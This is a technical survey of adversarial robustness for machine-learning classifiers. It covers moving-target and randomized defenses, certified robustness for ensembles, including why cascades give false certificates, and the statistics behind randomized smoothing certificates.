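Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, compared StratDef with MTDeep, DeepMTD and the first version of Morphence. DeepMTD works like the design of Song and colleagues. The attacker wants a detector to label a malicious program as harmless and may add features found in harmless programs or, on Android, also remove some features. The program must keep working, so the perturbation set is quite different from the small pixel changes in image experiments.

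The transfer attack sends programs to the detector, trains four different types of substitute model on its outputs, and alters malware until it evades at least three of them. The attacker doesn't know that the target is a moving-target defense. On the two Android collections, up to 96% of these altered programs also evaded the target, depending on the defense. On the Windows collection, where the attacker could only add features, the highest rate was 42%.

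A second attack, which needs no substitute models, copies features from harmless programs into the malware and checks the detector's answer as it goes. Its average evasion rate across all the defenses, including some that were not moving targets, was 69% to 90%, depending on the collection of programs. It evaded most defenses with fewer than 150 queries, whereas Morphence replaces its models only after 1,000.

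In this setting, MTDeep's solver always chose a single model, and DeepMTD's answers barely varied, perhaps because it makes new models only when idle. Rashid and Such resubmitted each program that had evaded a defense 100 more times, and it evaded MTDeep, DeepMTD and Morphence every time. Only StratDef's answers varied. Programs from the transfer attack evaded it again 95% of the time on one Android collection, 65% on the other and 53% on the Windows collection. StratDef also did well in the comparison overall, though its designers, Rashid and Such, ran the tests.

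Rashid and Such could also estimate when Morphence replaced its models by sending it the same program thousands of times and watching for changes in the answer. An attacker who knows how many queries trigger a replacement can finish before the models change, or time an attack to begin with a new pool. Rashid and Such therefore recommend that models change independently of users' queries, and that defenders look for suspicious sequences of queries.

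### Many attempts with fresh draws

The earlier calculation for an attacker who keeps sending one altered input also covers an attacker who varies it. If no allowed change succeeds with probability above b, and the defense makes a fresh, independent draw for every attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most

1 − (1 − b)^N.

This holds even if the attacker bases each change to the input on earlier answers, because those answers contain no information about the next draw. With b = 0.05 and N = 50, the limit on the chance of at least one success is 92%. An attacker who succeeds with probability 5% per attempt has a better than even chance of at least one success within 14 attempts. To keep the limit below 10% over 50 attempts, the defender would need b to be about 0.002.

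A defender often knows only the adversarial risk, which is an average over inputs. Using it in place of b gives an upper limit on the average chance of success, because the formula is concave in b and an uneven spread can only lower the result. If every input has an error probability of 5%, at least one of fifty attempts succeeds 92% of the time. If 5% of inputs always fail and the others never do, the average stays at 5% however many attempts are made. But an attacker who can choose which input to alter will choose one that always fails.

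The formula also holds only if the draws are independent. In the earlier example, each of three members is fooled by a different change. With fresh draws, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If the defense instead draws one member and keeps it, repeating one change succeeds with probability only 1/3, but trying the three changes in turn is certain to succeed by the third attempt. A system that keeps its models for a day or a thousand queries is vulnerable to an attacker who tries different changes in turn.

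### Fixed or fresh noise

Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect smoothing. In practice, a system estimates the smoothed classifier's answer by taking a vote over a limited number of noisy copies, so the result can vary when the vote is close. They ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The share of images that survived every attempt fell steadily as attempts were added if each prediction used fresh noise, but stayed constant if every prediction used the same noise. Fixed noise did better even when each vote used 100 copies, the number in the original method.

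The smoothing certificate does not hold when the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it, because the certificate assumes that the noise sample is independent of the input. An attacker who knows the sample can search for a perturbation that makes the classifier fail on those particular noise patterns. In the reported tests, however, projected gradient descent succeeded about equally often against fixed and fresh noise when each vote used at least five noisy copies.

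Randomness made more difference for DiffPure, a purification defense that adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to try to remove both the noise and the attacker's change. The defense kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise. Because a single fixed pattern keeps about three quarters of the robustness, Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise.

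It is hard to say how much of the remaining 21 points is real protection. Fresh noise does make the attack harder, because one change has to work against draws still to come. But the attacks also seem to have become weaker. An attacker facing two alternating patterns could attack only the first, which would leave accuracy at 67% on that pattern and at most 100% on the second, an average of no more than 83.5%. The attack on both patterns left accuracy at 83%, which is hardly better for the attacker. An attack on the first pattern alone would do equally well if the defense were right on 99% of images under the second, and few defended CIFAR-10 classifiers are that accurate even on unaltered images.

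### When randomness is still worth having

Lucas and colleagues advise designers to avoid randomness where possible and, if they do use it, to test a deterministic version as well. The test is worthwhile for any defense. Avoiding randomness makes sense when an attacker can retry without penalty and needs only one success, because a randomized defense with any fixed weakness will then eventually fail.

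Failures often do cost something. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability b, and the defender detects and blocks the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked with probability

b / (b + d − bd).

For b = 0.05, this is 34% if the defender notices one in ten failed attempts and 10% if the defender notices half of them. Against a deterministic model studied offline, the attacker may succeed on the first attempt, so there are no failed attempts to detect. Randomness with good monitoring can therefore be the better choice at an input where the best available deterministic model has a known weakness, but randomness adds nothing if some deterministic model has a certificate at that input.

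Randomness also makes it harder to search for a harmful change through queries, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. Many black-box attacks compare answers to slightly different inputs, and randomness in the answers makes the comparison less reliable. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, propose RESSAP to hinder such searches in uses such as fraud detection. RESSAP trains many weak classifiers on different subsets of the features and answers each query with a random selection of them. The attacker sees only the predicted class and wants to use few queries, since they cost money and may attract attention.

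Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues measure robustness by the number of queries an attacker needs, using one search method on synthetic data. This test result applies only to that method, and another may need fewer queries. It also gives little information about robustness to a white-box attacker, who can search on a private copy of the system and send only the finished input.

### Fixing the draws in advance

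A defender can sometimes keep the benefit of randomness and still always give the same answer to the same input. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) draw t random settings once, before deployment, and answer every input by a majority vote over them. Their theorem covers inputs for which the error probability is at most 1/2 − η under every allowed change, where η is a positive margin.

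For any one change, a majority of the t draws is then very unlikely to be wrong, and this probability shrinks exponentially as t grows. Adding up these small probabilities over all the allowed changes limits the chance that any of them defeats the vote. Once a sample has passed for every change, the attacker may know the draws and try as often as they like. This is a stronger position than secret draws, but the argument needs a finite perturbation set A. The theorem asks for

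t = (100 / η²) × log( |A| / δ ),

where |A| is the number of allowed changes and δ is a small allowance for bad luck in the sample. The constant is generous. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays, gives the same protection at one input with t = log(|A|/δ) / (2η²).

For an attacker with a thousand possible changes, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this smaller formula requires 576 draws. On CIFAR-10, changing each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by up to 8 steps allows 17^3072 possible changes. The formula uses the logarithm of that number, about 8,700, but still requires about 435,000 draws. With the theorem's own constant, the number of draws rises to 87 million. Each prediction takes one run of the network per draw.

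The vote can also be less robust than the random classifier it replaces. It has no guarantee on inputs where the error probability is at least 1/2 − η, and an adversarial risk of ε only ensures that such inputs make up at most 2ε/(1 − 2η) of the data. With ε = 0.2 and η = 0.1, they could make up half the data.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on a defense whose first layer contains random filters. They fixed 11 sets of filters, trained a network for each, and took a vote among the networks. Under AutoAttack, the vote correctly classified 66.96% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.91% for a vote over 30 fresh draws from the original defense. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because the networks were trained for their particular filters and 11 is far too few. The figures also look too high. Accuracy was 63.02% under projected gradient descent alone, and it should not have been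 higher under AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks that is normally stronger.

### What renewing the models restores

If an attacker knows how a defense makes new models, including the base network and the distribution of the random changes to its weights, each renewal is a fresh draw from an infinite ensemble. The bounds for randomized ensembles then apply to the first attempt after a renewal. But the defense keeps this draw instead of drawing a new member for every input, so the attacker can learn about it from then on.

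Replacing the models can therefore restore secrecy that the defense has lost through theft or its answers to queries. It can also stop an altered input from working indefinitely, provided the input doesn't transfer to the new models. To do either in time, the defender has to replace the models before the attacker learns enough to succeed, which often took fewer than 150 queries in the malware tests.

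Renewing models more often does not lower the success rate of a change that fools a given share of the models the process can produce. If a change fools 17% of new models, it works after about one renewal in six on average. The attacker's chance of at least one success also accumulates across renewals. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most b, however much the attacker has learned about the current models, the upper limit on that chance is the same for ten successive pools that each allow 100 attempts as for 1,000 attempts that each face a fresh draw. For b = 0.05, that limit is practically 1.

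## From guarantees for members to a guarantee for the ensemble

A bound on the probability that one attempt succeeds gives less protection as an attacker keeps trying, but a certificate holds for any number of attempts. Verifiers, the programs that search for certificates, mostly work on one network at a time, so a defender with an ensemble usually has a separate result for each member. Whether those results imply a certificate for the whole ensemble depends on how the ensemble combines its members' answers.

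### What the members' certificates prove

At a given input, call a member certified if a verifier has proved that it returns the right class under every allowed change.

In a randomized ensemble, the certified members classify x + δ correctly for any δ the attacker picks, so only the uncertified members can be wrong. The attacker's success probability is therefore at most the probability of drawing an uncertified member. If three of five equally likely members are certified, this bound is 2/5. The true probability may be lower, because the two uncertified members may be robust despite lacking a certificate, or no single δ may fool both.

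A majority vote is certified if more than half of its members are certified. Those members all vote for the right class under every allowed change, so that class always keeps its majority. In an ensemble of five, three certificates are therefore enough. Two certificates give the vote no guarantee, but drawing one member at random still fails with probability at most 3/5.

Neither proof depends on how the members work, so the members can be different kinds of model and use different verifiers. However, the ensemble's guarantee covers only the changes that all the certificates it relies on cover. If one certificate holds for l2 changes up to 0.5 and another for l-infinity changes up to 2/255, the guarantee covers only changes within both limits.

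Other ways of combining answers need more certificates or fewer:

| Rule | Answer | What the members' certificates guarantee at one input |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | One member's answer | Error probability at most the chance of drawing an uncertified member |
| Majority vote | The class with more than half the votes | Always right if more than half are certified |
| Unanimity | The common answer, or a rejection if members disagree | Never a wrong answer if one is certified, but possibly a rejection |
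| Score average | The class with the highest total score | Always right if all are certified |
| Cascade | The answer of the first member that can certify its own | Always right if all are certified, but one certificate is not enough |

### Five members with a risk of 0.2

Often the defender knows how frequently each member fails but not on which inputs. Suppose five members each have adversarial risk 0.2. A majority vote fails on an input only if one change fools at least three of them. The five risks add up to 1, so an average of one member can be fooled per input. Since at least three can be fooled on every input where the vote fails, the vote can fail on at most a third of inputs.

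A majority vote can have a higher risk than any of its members. Suppose the harmful changes fool five members in the patterns 11100, 01110, 00111, 10011 and 11001, where 1 marks a fooled member. Each pattern occurs on one fifteenth of the inputs, and the fooled members all give the same wrong class. Each member is fooled in three of the five patterns, so its risk is 3/15, or 0.2. The vote fails in all five, so its risk is 1/3. Drawing one member uniformly at random fails with probability 3/5 on these same inputs, so its risk is also 0.2.

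For any odd number M of equally risky members, by the same count, the vote's risk is at most 2M/(M + 1) times that of one member, which is always less than double. If no change fools more than two of the five members, the vote never fails. The five members' risks alone therefore establish only that the vote's risk is between 0 and 1/3.

A common shortcut is to assume that the members fail independently. The chance that three or more of the five are vulnerable at a random input would then be

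10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The vote would look more than three times as robust as one member, and nearly six times as robust as in the bad arrangement.

### Why failures are not independent

Some images are hard for every network. Suppose each member is vulnerable with probability 0.8 on a hard quarter of the images, independently of the other members, and never vulnerable on the rest. Each member still has risk 0.2, but three or more are vulnerable on 23.6% of all images, four times the figure from the shortcut.

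The attacker also chooses the change after studying the members. Suppose there are three members and a million allowed changes, and each change independently fools each member with probability 1%. A change picked at random fools all three with probability one in a million. But the attacker can search all million changes, and the chance that at least one fools all three is 63%. So even if the members' errors are independent on any one change, the attacker can still break the ensemble by searching.

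The networks in the DVERGE ensemble described earlier resisted changes aimed at a partner 87% of the time. If their failures had been independent, such a change would have fooled all three on less than 2% of images. An attack aimed at all three networks fooled all three on at least 55% of images.

Some theory supports diversity. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the set of all models in a family that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. When inputs are altered to fool one model, its error rate on them differs from a second model's by at most the share of those inputs on which the two models disagree. A second model that answers almost exactly like the attacked one must therefore fail almost as often. Disagreement is necessary for protection, but with three or more classes two models can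 disagree and both be wrong.

For linear classifiers, an l2 attack of length η against one classifier reduces another's distance from its boundary by exactly η times the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. If the vectors are at right angles, the second classifier's distance doesn't change. However, the formula only covers attacks aimed at the first classifier alone. Suppose both boundaries are 0.6 away, at right angles, and the attack budget is 1. A perturbation of length 1 halfway between the two directions moves the input 0.71 towards each boundary and fools both classifiers.

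The formula suits the main use Hsu and colleagues intend, which is switching to a different model once an attack on the current one is discovered. In their tests on small decision trees, an attack on the most accurate tree was least effective against the trees whose predictions differed most from that tree's. Another theorem in the paper shows that enough diversity in an ensemble can make a single perturbation less likely to affect all the members. This is weaker than a certificate, because one such perturbation is enough for an attacker. Hsu and colleagues say they do not claim that any single measure of diversity guarantees robustness to all adaptive attacks.

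### Cascades

A cascade seems the easiest way to use certified members. It runs them in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that can certify its own prediction at that input. If none can, it returns the last member's answer without a certificate. One member's certificate is treated as a certificate for the whole cascade, so the cascade appears to certify every input that any member can certify. Wong and colleagues built cascades this way in 2018, training each new network on the inputs that the earlier ones could not certify.

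Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that these certificates can be false even when every member's own certificates are correct. Two classifiers on a line are enough to show it. Let the attacker move an input by up to 1:

- The first member answers "cat" below −0.5 and "dog" above.
- The second member answers "cat" below 1.2 and "dog" above.

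Suppose a picture of a cat is at position 0. The first member classifies it as a dog, but its decision boundary is only 0.5 away, which is too close to certify that answer. The second member classifies it as a cat, and its boundary is 1.2 away, which is far enough to certify. The cascade therefore returns "cat" and marks the answer as certified.

Now the attacker moves the picture to 0.8. The second member still answers "cat", as its certificate guarantees. But the first member's boundary is now 1.3 away, so the first member can certify "dog". Because it comes first in the order, the cascade returns the wrong answer, "dog", with a certificate.

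The second member's certificate guarantees that the member's answer will not change, but not that the cascade will keep using that member. An attacker can change which member answers by perturbing the input, because the choice of member depends on which certificates succeed.

CasA, the attack by Mangal and colleagues, exploits this directly. It looks for members that give a different class from the cascade at the original input. For each one, it searches for a change to the input that lets this member certify its answer while every earlier member fails to certify. Members that agree with the cascade are not worth targeting in this way, because if one of them certified a different class at a point within the budget, that certificate would also cover the original input, where the member gives another answer. The last member is an exception because it answers even without a certificate, so the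 attack only has to stop the earlier members from certifying and make the last member wrong.

Running the verifier inside the search is slow, so CasA normally uses the gap between a network's two highest scores as a stand-in for whether the network can certify. On one MNIST cascade, this cut the time for 32 images from over four minutes to under four seconds. It also made the attack slightly weaker, leaving 7.67% accuracy instead of 4.93%.

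Mangal and colleagues attacked 15 of the published cascades. The table shows five of them, with MNIST pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Data and budget | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed as certified | Cascade, accuracy under CasA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| MNIST, l2 1.58 | 43.34% | 74.66% | 45.73% |
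| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

In the first row, the attack succeeded on 88.71% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. The first network alone would have provided valid certificates for 95.54% of the test set.

Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the certified accuracy of its best member. Their results support this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every cascade stayed above its best member's certified accuracy. This doesn't show that those cascades are more robust, since a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy. But false certificates were much rarer on CIFAR-10, at 3% to 18% of the images claimed as certified, compared with 41% to 89% on MNIST. The proof of unsoundness still applies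 to all the cascades, so none of the published certified accuracies for cascades is valid.

### A vote that keeps its certificates

As a repair, Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote with a stricter test. The ensemble returns the class with the most votes, whether or not the members behind it can certify their answers. It declares the result certified only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

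This is sound because certified members' votes stay the same under any allowed change. At worst, every uncertified vote goes to the strongest rival, and by the condition that rival still has fewer votes than the winner.

With many classes, a plurality vote can be certified even when no class has a certified majority. Suppose three of seven members are certified for "cat", one each for "dog", "horse" and "bird", and the seventh is uncertified. Even if the seventh votes for a rival, that rival gets only two votes, so "cat" still wins with three.

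A vote can also certify more inputs than any of its members, or fewer. Mangal and colleagues imagine three members that each certify 50 out of 100 inputs. If 75 inputs are each certified by exactly two members, the vote certifies all 75. If instead all three members certify the same 25 inputs and each of the other 75 is certified by only one, the vote certifies just 25. By the same reasoning, a majority vote over five networks with certified accuracies of 35.84%, like the easily verified one from 2026 described at the start, could have a certified accuracy anywhere from 0 to 59.7%.

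Real networks came nowhere near the favourable case. When the members of Wong and colleagues' first MNIST cascade voted with equal weight, certified accuracy fell from 95.54% to 0.01%. Each later network was trained on images the earlier ones could not certify, so two of them rarely certified the same image. Mangal and colleagues then used an optimizer to choose the weights, but it usually gave more than 99% of the weight to one network, so the ensemble only matched that network's certified accuracy.

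Training the members independently didn't help either. On MNIST, votes among three such networks certified about as many images as the best single network, or slightly fewer. On CIFAR-10, with l2 changes up to 36/255, the vote certified 37.07% of images, while the best member certified 46.05%. Mangal and colleagues conclude that independently trained members overlap too much in the images they certify. Overlap alone cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, because if all the members certified the same images, the vote would do no worse than any of them.

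### Averaging scores

Many ensembles add up scores instead of counting votes. The total score is the output of one large network, so a verifier can treat the whole ensemble as a single model. But averaging can make an ensemble less robust than every member, as another one-dimensional example shows.

Suppose half the inputs are labeled positive and are at +2, and the other half are labeled negative and are at −2. The attacker can move an input by up to 2.5. One classifier's score is x + 1 and the other's is x − 1, and each predicts positive when its score is above 0. Both classify all unaltered inputs correctly.

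The first classifier's boundary is at −1. The positive inputs are 3 away from it and safe, while the negative inputs are 1 away and vulnerable. The second classifier's boundary is at +1, so its positive inputs are vulnerable and its negative inputs are safe. Each classifier has risk 1/2, and so does a random draw between them. The average of the two scores is x, so the ensemble's boundary is at 0. Every input is 2 away from this boundary, which is within the attacker's reach, so the averaged classifier has risk 1.

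If the budget were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the averaged classifier would have risk 0, while each member would still have risk 1/2. Averaging replaced the distances 3 and 1 with 2 everywhere, and whether that helps depends on the budget. As Dbouk and Shanbhag note, score averaging is not inherently more vulnerable than a random draw just because it lacks a worst-case guarantee.

The same reasoning yields certificates for averaged ensembles. A classifier's margin is the right class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is a Lipschitz constant, the prediction stays correct within a distance of the margin divided by L. For an ensemble that averages its members' scores, dividing the average of their margins by the average of their constants gives a certified radius. When every member gives the right class, this radius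 lies between the members' smallest and largest radii, so the calculation can never certify a larger radius for the ensemble than for its best member at that input.

In *Certifying Ensembles*, Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) replace the Lipschitz constant with a set S that describes how steeply the score can change in each direction. They call this S-Lipschitz continuity and use it to work out when an ensemble of robust classifiers is more robust than every member and when it is less robust.

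The eastern and northern lines from earlier show how direction matters. Each line is 1 unit from the input, so each member is safe up to a distance of 1, and averaging the Lipschitz constants gives the ensemble the same radius. But one margin falls only as the input moves east and the other only as it moves north, so their average falls fastest towards the north-east, by 0.71 per unit. The ensemble is therefore safe up to a distance of 1.41.

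Ensembling lowers the radius most when members predict different classes. At x = 0, a classifier with score x + 1 predicts positive with radius 1, and a classifier with score x − 0.9 predicts negative with radius 0.9. Their average, x + 0.05, predicts positive with radius 0.05, so a small move to the left flips the ensemble even though both members are robust at that input.

### Choosing the weights

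Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, look for weights that make the members' sensitivities cancel. Their method, RobBoost, starts with a verifier that places a linear function below each member's margin. At an input x, member t's margin after a change δ is at least cₜ + Lₜ·δ, where cₜ is a number and Lₜ lists how sensitive the bound is to each pixel. Against l-infinity changes up to ε, the worst case for an ensemble with weights αₜ is

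Σ αₜcₜ − ε × ‖ Σ αₜLₜ ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. If this is positive for every wrong class, the ensemble has a certificate at x.

The members' sensitivities are summed with their signs, so they can cancel. Suppose ε is 0.4 and two members each have c = 1, with sensitivities (2, 1) and (2, −1). Each member's bound is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so neither has a certificate. With equal weights, the combined sensitivity is (2, 0) and the bound is 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. The ensemble therefore has a certificate that cannot be found by counting the members' certificates.

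RobBoost adjusts one weight at a time to raise these bounds across the training images. Before it starts, it discards images on which every member's bound is negative, which removed 14% of the examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two-member example shows that an ensemble can help on such images, contrary to the reason given for discarding them, so this step leaves out some of the images where weighting could help most.

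Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 small MNIST networks and 11 small CIFAR-10 networks of various designs, all trained to be verifiable. On MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy was 63.39% with the chosen weights and 61.40% with equal weights. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 50.49% and 48.32% at 2/255, and 25.73% and 25.50% at 8/255. When five members shared one design, the best weights were close to equal. Training new members to fix the ensemble's weak points helped more on MNIST, where certified accuracy rose from 60.2% for one network to 65.4% for an ensemble of up to five. Most of that gain came from the first two or three members.

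### Certifying members together

In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) try to prove that no single change to an input defeats the members together. They consider majority votes, averaged scores and a unanimity rule that rejects an input unless all members agree. Under the unanimity rule, an attacker has to make every member give the same wrong class. One certified member prevents this, but an ensemble can be safe without one if different changes fool different members.

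A certificate for the averaged scores covers some of these cases. If every member gave the same wrong class, that class would outscore the right one in each member and therefore in the average. So if no allowed change makes the average wrong, none can make all members give the same wrong class.

For their experiments on MNIST, Jonas and Evans trained each network to resist changes only to certain digits. In the ensemble of ten, each network protects one digit. With l-infinity changes up to 0.1, the averaged ensembles had these certified accuracies:

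| Ensemble | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network, trained on all digits | 72.7% |
| Two networks | 78.1% |
| Five networks | 85.3% |
| Ten networks | 85.6% |

Certifying the members one by one came close to these figures for unanimity, with 85.4% for ten networks. For a majority vote over five networks, it certified almost no images. Each network protects only two digits, so usually at most one member can be certified on a given image, and a majority needs three.

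The ten-network ensemble improved on a weak baseline, but its certified accuracy was well below that of better-trained single networks. Single networks released in 2018, which Mangal and colleagues used as a baseline, had certified accuracies of about 95% on the same dataset at the same budget.

Unanimity also gives a weaker guarantee than the other rules, because Jonas and Evans count a rejection as safe. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering can do so by fooling one member. With ten networks, the ensemble gave a wrong answer on 0.1% of unaltered images and rejected 9.7% of them.

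### How hard joint verification is

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* that deciding whether one change fools all the members is NP-hard, even for a single input. Their proof builds on a problem already known to be NP-hard, deciding whether a network has an input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. They turn each limit into a classifier that errs exactly when the input meets that limit. A change that fools all the classifiers then exists only if some input meets every limit.

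Their verifier handles a more general problem. The attacker picks a random mixture of attacks, and the ensemble then uses whichever member is most accurate against that mixture, rather than voting or drawing a member at random. The highest error rate the attacker can force equals the lowest adversarial risk that a randomized ensemble of the same members can reach on the same images, because the order of moves doesn't matter in a finite game like this when both sides can randomize. A proof that no mixture reaches an error rate of α therefore also proves that some choice of drawing probabilities keeps the risk below α.

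Gross and colleagues formulate the problem for two kinds of solver. An SMT solver checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can hold together. A mixed-integer solver handles linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. The mixed-integer form suits networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, because one 0-or-1 variable per unit can record which case applies.

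In the main-text benchmarks, the ensembles had two or three networks, the images measured at most 10 by 10 pixels, and each problem covered up to four images in two classes. The mixed-integer solver finished most problems within a few minutes. The SMT solver never proved an ensemble robust within the two-hour limit. For one ensemble trained on traffic signs, the mixed-integer solver took 17 seconds when the pixel changes could total at most 0.01, but ran out of time when the limit was 0.1.

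Most of the successful proofs also used α = 1. These proofs show only that the attacker cannot make every network wrong on every test image. An ensemble could meet that standard even if the attacker could fool all its members on three images out of four.

Joint verification quickly gets harder as members are added, because the numbers of cases for each member multiply. Suppose that each of five networks has 20 ReLU units that could be either active or inactive within the perturbation set. Checking the networks separately involves at most about 5 million combinations, while checking them together involves up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Solvers rule out most combinations without examining them, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of members.

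By 2026, better training had raised certified accuracy more than combining networks had in these early studies. The best single network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 25.73% for the 2019 ensemble of up to 11 networks. But this gain depends on training networks to be easy to verify. At this perturbation budget, verifiers still prove almost nothing about even one ordinary adversarially trained network, and an exact joint proof for several would require solving a larger problem of the same kind. *CEAR* avoids this by using randomized smoothing, which needs only the ensemble's predictions on noisy inputs.

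## Randomized smoothing: guarantees from a vote under noise

The proof behind randomized smoothing uses how often the base classifier gives each answer on noisy copies of the input, and nothing else about the classifier. The classifier can therefore have any size and design, and can even be a remote service that returns only labels.

### Why noise makes a proof possible

A network can give different answers to x and x + δ however short δ is. Adding noise means that the network instead receives a random image from a cloud centred on x, or from the same cloud shifted by δ. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap so much that most noisy images could have come from either. Any classifier must then give each answer with similar probability on both clouds.

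Smoothing normally uses Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and a change δ of l2 length 0.25, the distributions of noisy images around x and x + δ share about 80% of their probability, so the probability of any set of images differs between them by at most 20 percentage points. The images that the base classifier gets right form one such set. If the classifier is right with probability 90% on noisy copies of x, it is right with probability at least 70% on noisy copies of x + δ, and the majority answer stays the same.

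The noise is much larger than the change it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 28, but almost all of it is at right angles to δ, in directions where the two clouds are identical. Only the noise along δ can hide the change, and its typical size is 0.5. The number of pixels therefore doesn't appear in the bound, although it affects smoothing in other ways.

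### The worst base classifier

The 70% figure holds for every base classifier, but it is not the best possible. Cohen and colleagues found the exact minimum by working out which base classifier would lose the most accuracy when the input moves.

Suppose the base classifier is right with probability p around x, and the attacker's change has length r. For a noisy image z, let t be the distance from x to z measured along the direction of the change. The image is

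exp( (rt − r²/2) / σ² )

times as likely around x + δ as around x. This ratio depends only on t and grows with it, because images further along that direction are nearer to the shifted centre.

The worst classifier is right on the images with the lowest ratios, those with t below some cutoff c, and wrong on all others. Any other classifier that is right equally often around x must be wrong on some images below the cutoff and right on an equally probable set above it. Images above the cutoff have higher ratios, so the other classifier is right more often around x + δ. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians normally use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

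Around x, t has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The worst classifier is therefore right with probability p if c = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Around x + δ the mean of t is r, so the probability that t falls below c becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

Every base classifier that is right with probability p around x is right at least this often after a change of length r.

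The worst classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the change. Because the base classifier could be this one, no stronger bound follows from p alone. Real networks are not linear, and the bound is usually pessimistic for them. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radii, the attack succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the radius and 53% at twice the radius. A stronger attack might succeed on more.

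### Two guarantees from one bound

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the bound gives these values:

| Length of the change | Base classifier right at least | Error of a single noisy draw | Vote under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | Right |
| 0.25 | 78% | At most 22% | Right |
| 0.5 | 61% | At most 39% | Right |
| 0.64 | 50% | At most 50% | Limit of the certificate |
| 1 | 24% | At most 76% | No guarantee |

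The smoothed classifier returns the majority answer, so it stays correct as long as the bound is above 1/2. This holds for every change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.64 here. The same formula gives a different guarantee for a noise-injection classifier, which predicts from one noisy draw. A change of length 0.25 fools it with probability at most 0.22 per attempt, and the attacker's overall chance of success grows with repeated attempts. As with ensembles, the vote has the stronger guarantee for small changes but none for larger ones, where the single draw still has a guarantee.

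With more than two classes, a class can win with less than half of the votes. Let p_A be the probability of the top class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. After a change of length r, the top class keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The same argument in reverse shows that no rival rises above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two expressions meet when r reaches

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

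so no shorter change can alter the answer. If the runner-up has all the remaining probability, this reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the remaining probability is spread over several rivals, the radius is larger. Suppose σ is 0.5, the top class has probability 0.6 and four rivals have 0.1 each. The formula gives a radius of 0.38, compared with 0.13 if the four rivals counted as one.

### Certifying an input from samples

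The probabilities under noise have to be estimated. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input and pick the most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on the true probability of the class, using a method that overshoots with probability at most α, normally 0.001.
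4. If the lower bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new samples because the first step picks a class for its high count, and that count probably overstates the class's probability. Picking the wrong class doesn't invalidate the proof. If the class has a probability below 1/2, the lower bound exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α, so the procedure almost always abstains.

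The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one is exactly α. For k hits in n samples, it equals the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses this form to certify perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints for recognizing copies of an image.

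If 90,000 of 100,000 samples agree, the lower bound on the top class's probability is 0.897. For σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.632, only slightly below the 0.641 that a probability of exactly 0.9 would give. If 900 of 1,000 samples agree, the lower bound is 0.867 and the radius is 0.56.

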